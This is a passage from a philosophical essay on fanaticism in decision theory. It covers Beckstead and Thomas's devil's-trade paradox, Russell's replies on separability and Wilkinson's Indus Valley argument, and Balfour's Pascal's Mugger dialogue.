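The main argument for fanaticism is that it is hard to avoid. In a story by Beckstead and Thomas, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. He keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by 0.1 per cent.

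| Trades made | Happy years | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 693 | 10^693 | 1 in 2 |
| 4,603 | 10^4,603 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent, since it offers ten times as much life for a barely lower chance of getting it. But after 50,000 trades, you have given up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

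Enough of these trades lead to an offer like the mugger's. After about 693,000 of them, you have a ticket for 10^693,000 years with a probability of around 10^−301, which is what a complexity penalty gives a story of 1,000 bits. A googolplex years at the same probability would be far better. So if every trade is an improvement, and a series of improvements is itself an improvement, a 10^−301 chance of a googolplex happy years is better than one year for certain.

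Beckstead and Thomas show that the particular numbers don't matter. Any theory about the value of uncertain prospects has to accept at least one of three things:

1. **Recklessness**, their word for fanaticism. For any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite good is so large that this probability of getting it is better than the sure good.
2. **Timidity.** Sometimes no increase in the size of a good, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
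3. **Non-transitivity.** One prospect can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

The proof follows the devil's method. If you are never timid, then whatever ticket you hold, you will accept a slightly lower probability in exchange for a large enough payoff. A finite number of these trades can bring the probability as close to zero as you like. If betterness is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so never being timid makes you reckless.

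If you give up transitivity, you can welcome every trade and still prefer the ticket you started with. But then the devil could lead you through all 50,000 trades, charge you a small fee to return to your first ticket, and start again. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this kind of scheme "blatant exploitation". Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give up transitivity, though they think their paradox is a fair reason to take doing so more seriously.

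### The price of stopping

Tail discounting and a ceiling on utility are both forms of timidity, and each requires you to reject one of the devil's trades. Beckstead and Thomas give a second example in which it is even harder to say where to stop.

You have a 10 per cent chance of winning a raffle, and if you win, a machine will save 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to adjust the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives, except for one time in a hundred, when it saves only 999. She then offers to raise the 10,000 to 100,000 and lower the 999 to 998. Each further adjustment multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 adjustments, you have a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 lives, and otherwise you save nobody. A theory that prefers the original raffle because 9.9 per cent is less than 10 per cent has to reject at least one adjustment, although each looks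 like a clear improvement.

A timid theory can even favour long shots. In another of their examples, the historians of a utopia are almost certain that the past was wonderful too, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If value has a ceiling and the past was good, the world is already near that ceiling, so a benefit for everyone alive adds almost nothing. The same benefit could add much more if the past was terrible. It may therefore be better to do something that helps a few people only if there was a conspiracy than something that helps everyone only if there wasn't.

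Defenders of fanaticism also point out that nobody can picture the payoffs, so the feeling that a gamble is absurd may be unreliable. *Expected Utility Maximization*, an essay defending the standard theory, accepts that the theory can recommend options "that will predictably lose". Most people take such options without complaint when the probabilities are ordinary. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) gives the example of Kayla, who has a cough that is almost certainly an allergy but misses her mother's birthday to avoid a small risk of giving her grandfather COVID-19. She is right to stay away even though her sacrifice is probably pointless.

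### Distant lives and coin tosses

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a timid theory makes your choices depend on distant places you can't affect. Suppose a distant galaxy contains N people with probability p, and nobody otherwise. You can create either a trillion times N people here with the same probability p, or N people here with one-trillionth of that probability. The first option seems obviously better.

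In another version of the case, your large population would appear only if the distant people exist, and your small one only if they don't. Across both galaxies, the first option then gives an enormous population with probability p, and the second gives a small population with a probability very slightly above p. Timidity implies that in some case like this the first option is no better, even though your choice doesn't affect the other galaxy.

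Russell replies that the principle behind this argument, which he calls separability, can't be true in general if only the number of happy lives matters. Separability says that adding the same distant lives to two options never changes which is better. His counterexample uses three lotteries. Lottery W is a St Petersburg game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on happy people. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each prize is one person smaller, so W is better than either.

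By separability, a copy of W here and another in the distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But Russell links the lotteries with one extra coin:

| Extra coin | X creates | Y creates | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | 1 person | twice W, minus 1 | twice W |
| tails | twice W, minus 1 | 1 person | twice W |

X and Y each still have one chance in two of creating 1 person, one in four of creating 3, one in eight of creating 7, and so on. Yet together they always create exactly as many people as two copies of W, so they can't be worse.

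Russell concludes that distant events sometimes do matter in strange ways, which weakens the objection that timidity implies they do. His example needs a lottery with infinitely many possible outcomes. Separability might still hold for lotteries with finitely many, which would be enough to rescue the argument for fanaticism. But he sees no reason to believe this restricted principle that doesn't also support the general one.

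### What happened in the Indus Valley?

Hayden Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism, published in *Ethics* in 2022, includes a more elaborate argument about distant lives. Russell sets it out in three steps.

First, suppose fanaticism is false. Then some gamble with a tiny chance of a vast good is no better than a modest sure good.

Second, we know so little about the ancient Indus Valley that the total value of what happened there could have been extremely high or extremely low. A sure gain of one life brings the whole world's value up to a given target only if it would otherwise fall exactly one life short, while a gain of N lives does so if the shortfall is anything up to N, which is far more likely. If N is large enough, this makes up for the small chance that the gamble pays off. With enough uncertainty about the past, the gamble is then more likely than the sure gain to reach any target,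 so it must be better overall.

Third, imagine that archaeologists find out exactly what happened. A known history shouldn't affect the choice, so the gamble is once again no better than the sure good, whatever they discover. Someone who rejects fanaticism therefore has to prefer the gamble while knowing that learning the history would remove the preference. Wilkinson finds this far more absurd than accepting fanaticism.

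Russell answers that fanatics do the same thing. Suppose a fanatic can play either of two independent St Petersburg games, one of which pays slightly more than the other. The more generous game is better. But if the fanatic learned what it would pay, the amount would be finite, and a fanatic values an unplayed St Petersburg game above any finite amount. So whatever the fanatic learned, they would wish they had picked the less generous game. If preferences must never reverse like this, fanaticism is false, so Wilkinson can't use that requirement to support it.

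Here again, a weaker principle that applies only to finitely many possibilities can help support fanaticism, while the general principle counts against it. Russell says he doesn't know which view is true, but he is interested in one from the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who thinks one option is better than another only if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level. On that view, an extreme gamble is often neither better nor worse than a safe option, so you could refuse the stranger without saying that paying would be a mistake.

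Even if you are unsure whether value has an upper limit, a slight belief that it doesn't could determine what you do. Beckstead and Thomas derive this from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If you maximise expected utility and always prefer an option that ranks higher on every theory you believe to some degree, your utility must be a weighted sum of the utilities in those theories. If one of those utilities has no upper limit, neither does the sum. You could avoid this by following only the theory you find most likely.

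### Would a fanatic have to pay?

Fanaticism is a view about how to choose between a sure good and a tiny chance of a vast good, with nothing otherwise. The mugger's victim faces a different choice, because refusing to pay also carries tiny chances of enormous consequences. With linear utility and a complexity prior, neither paying nor refusing has a defined expected utility, so a fanatic needs some other way to compare them before concluding that the victim should hand over the five dollars.

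Infinite payoffs make the problem worse. If you would give up any finite number of happy years for a tiny chance of a sufficiently long life, you should give them up for the same tiny chance of an endless one. Beckstead and Thomas call this "infinity obsession". The stranger promises only a finite number of lives, so a fanatic of this kind would care mainly about whether the five dollars could do more for some infinite good elsewhere. Kosonen remarks that people who set out to do the most good might end up accepting Pascal's Wager and giving a tenth of their income to the local church, mosque or synagogue.

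Beckstead and Thomas think that, in practice, helping our descendants survive and flourish might be the best way to pursue both finite and infinite goods. But the reasons for ordinary choices would still become very strange. For example, the main reason to avoid smoking would be that you might live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value. They also imagine a future society that has to choose between building a utopia and looking for a way to achieve something infinitely good. If its people were obsessed with infinity, they would spend nearly everything on the search, even as they grew more and more certain that it would fail.

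### A pint for the future of humanity

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2020), a dialogue by Dylan Balfour, shows that the mugger doesn't need magic. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity, and that the brewery funds a laboratory that could make the vaccine but is £2 short on its electricity bill.

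Pascal gives the plague one chance in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the rest of the story one chance in a million, for a combined probability of one in a quadrillion (10^−15). He also accepts that the Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, or about ten quadrillion (10^16) lives. Buying the pint therefore saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of dying out later anyway, which reduces the figure to a tenth of a life. The mugger counts 20,000 days to a life, so this should be 2,000 days, but he tells Pascal it is 200, and Pascal buys the pint.

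Several of the earlier defences fail here. Pascal's credence is twice Monton's threshold. If £2 is worth a millionth of a life, the pint is still worth about ten times its price under a ceiling of a trillion lives. Hanson's limit for someone who decides the fate of 10^16 people is 100/10^16, or 10^−14, so Pascal's credence is already within it.

But Pascal gives in too easily. To refuse, he needs a credence below about 10^−20 in the mugger's story, which is an ordinary degree of disbelief in an absurdly specific claim from a man who wants a drink. A credence that low also wouldn't make him a Muggle, because 66 bits of evidence would bring him to even odds. In Xu's example, hearing three strangers' names provides more than that.

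Balfour's mugger then warns Pascal that the future of humanity will mug him for the rest of his life. If Pascal drives to one shop, he passes an embassy and might crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop has bright orange packaging, which might put some future leader in a rash mood, whereas the shop near the embassy uses a calming blue. The mugger answers that the two risks are very unlikely to be exactly equal, and that with so many lives at stake, even the smallest difference decides where Pascal should shop.

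This is harder to answer because nobody is lying to Pascal. Hiller and Hasan would say that the two risks cancel exactly if he has no reason to think either shop more dangerous. But he does have reasons, such as the embassy and the packaging, though they are far too weak and numerous for anyone to weigh.

Ignoring small probabilities would let Pascal refuse the mugger. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) examines whether it would also undermine longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is usually their expected effect on the far future. Kosonen had argued in her thesis that it would not, though it might change what longtermists should work on. The chance that one person's efforts will save humanity may fall below a threshold even when the chance that everyone's efforts together will do so is well above it. Like the asteroid crews, longtermists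 who ignore small probabilities then have to ask what they can achieve as a group.
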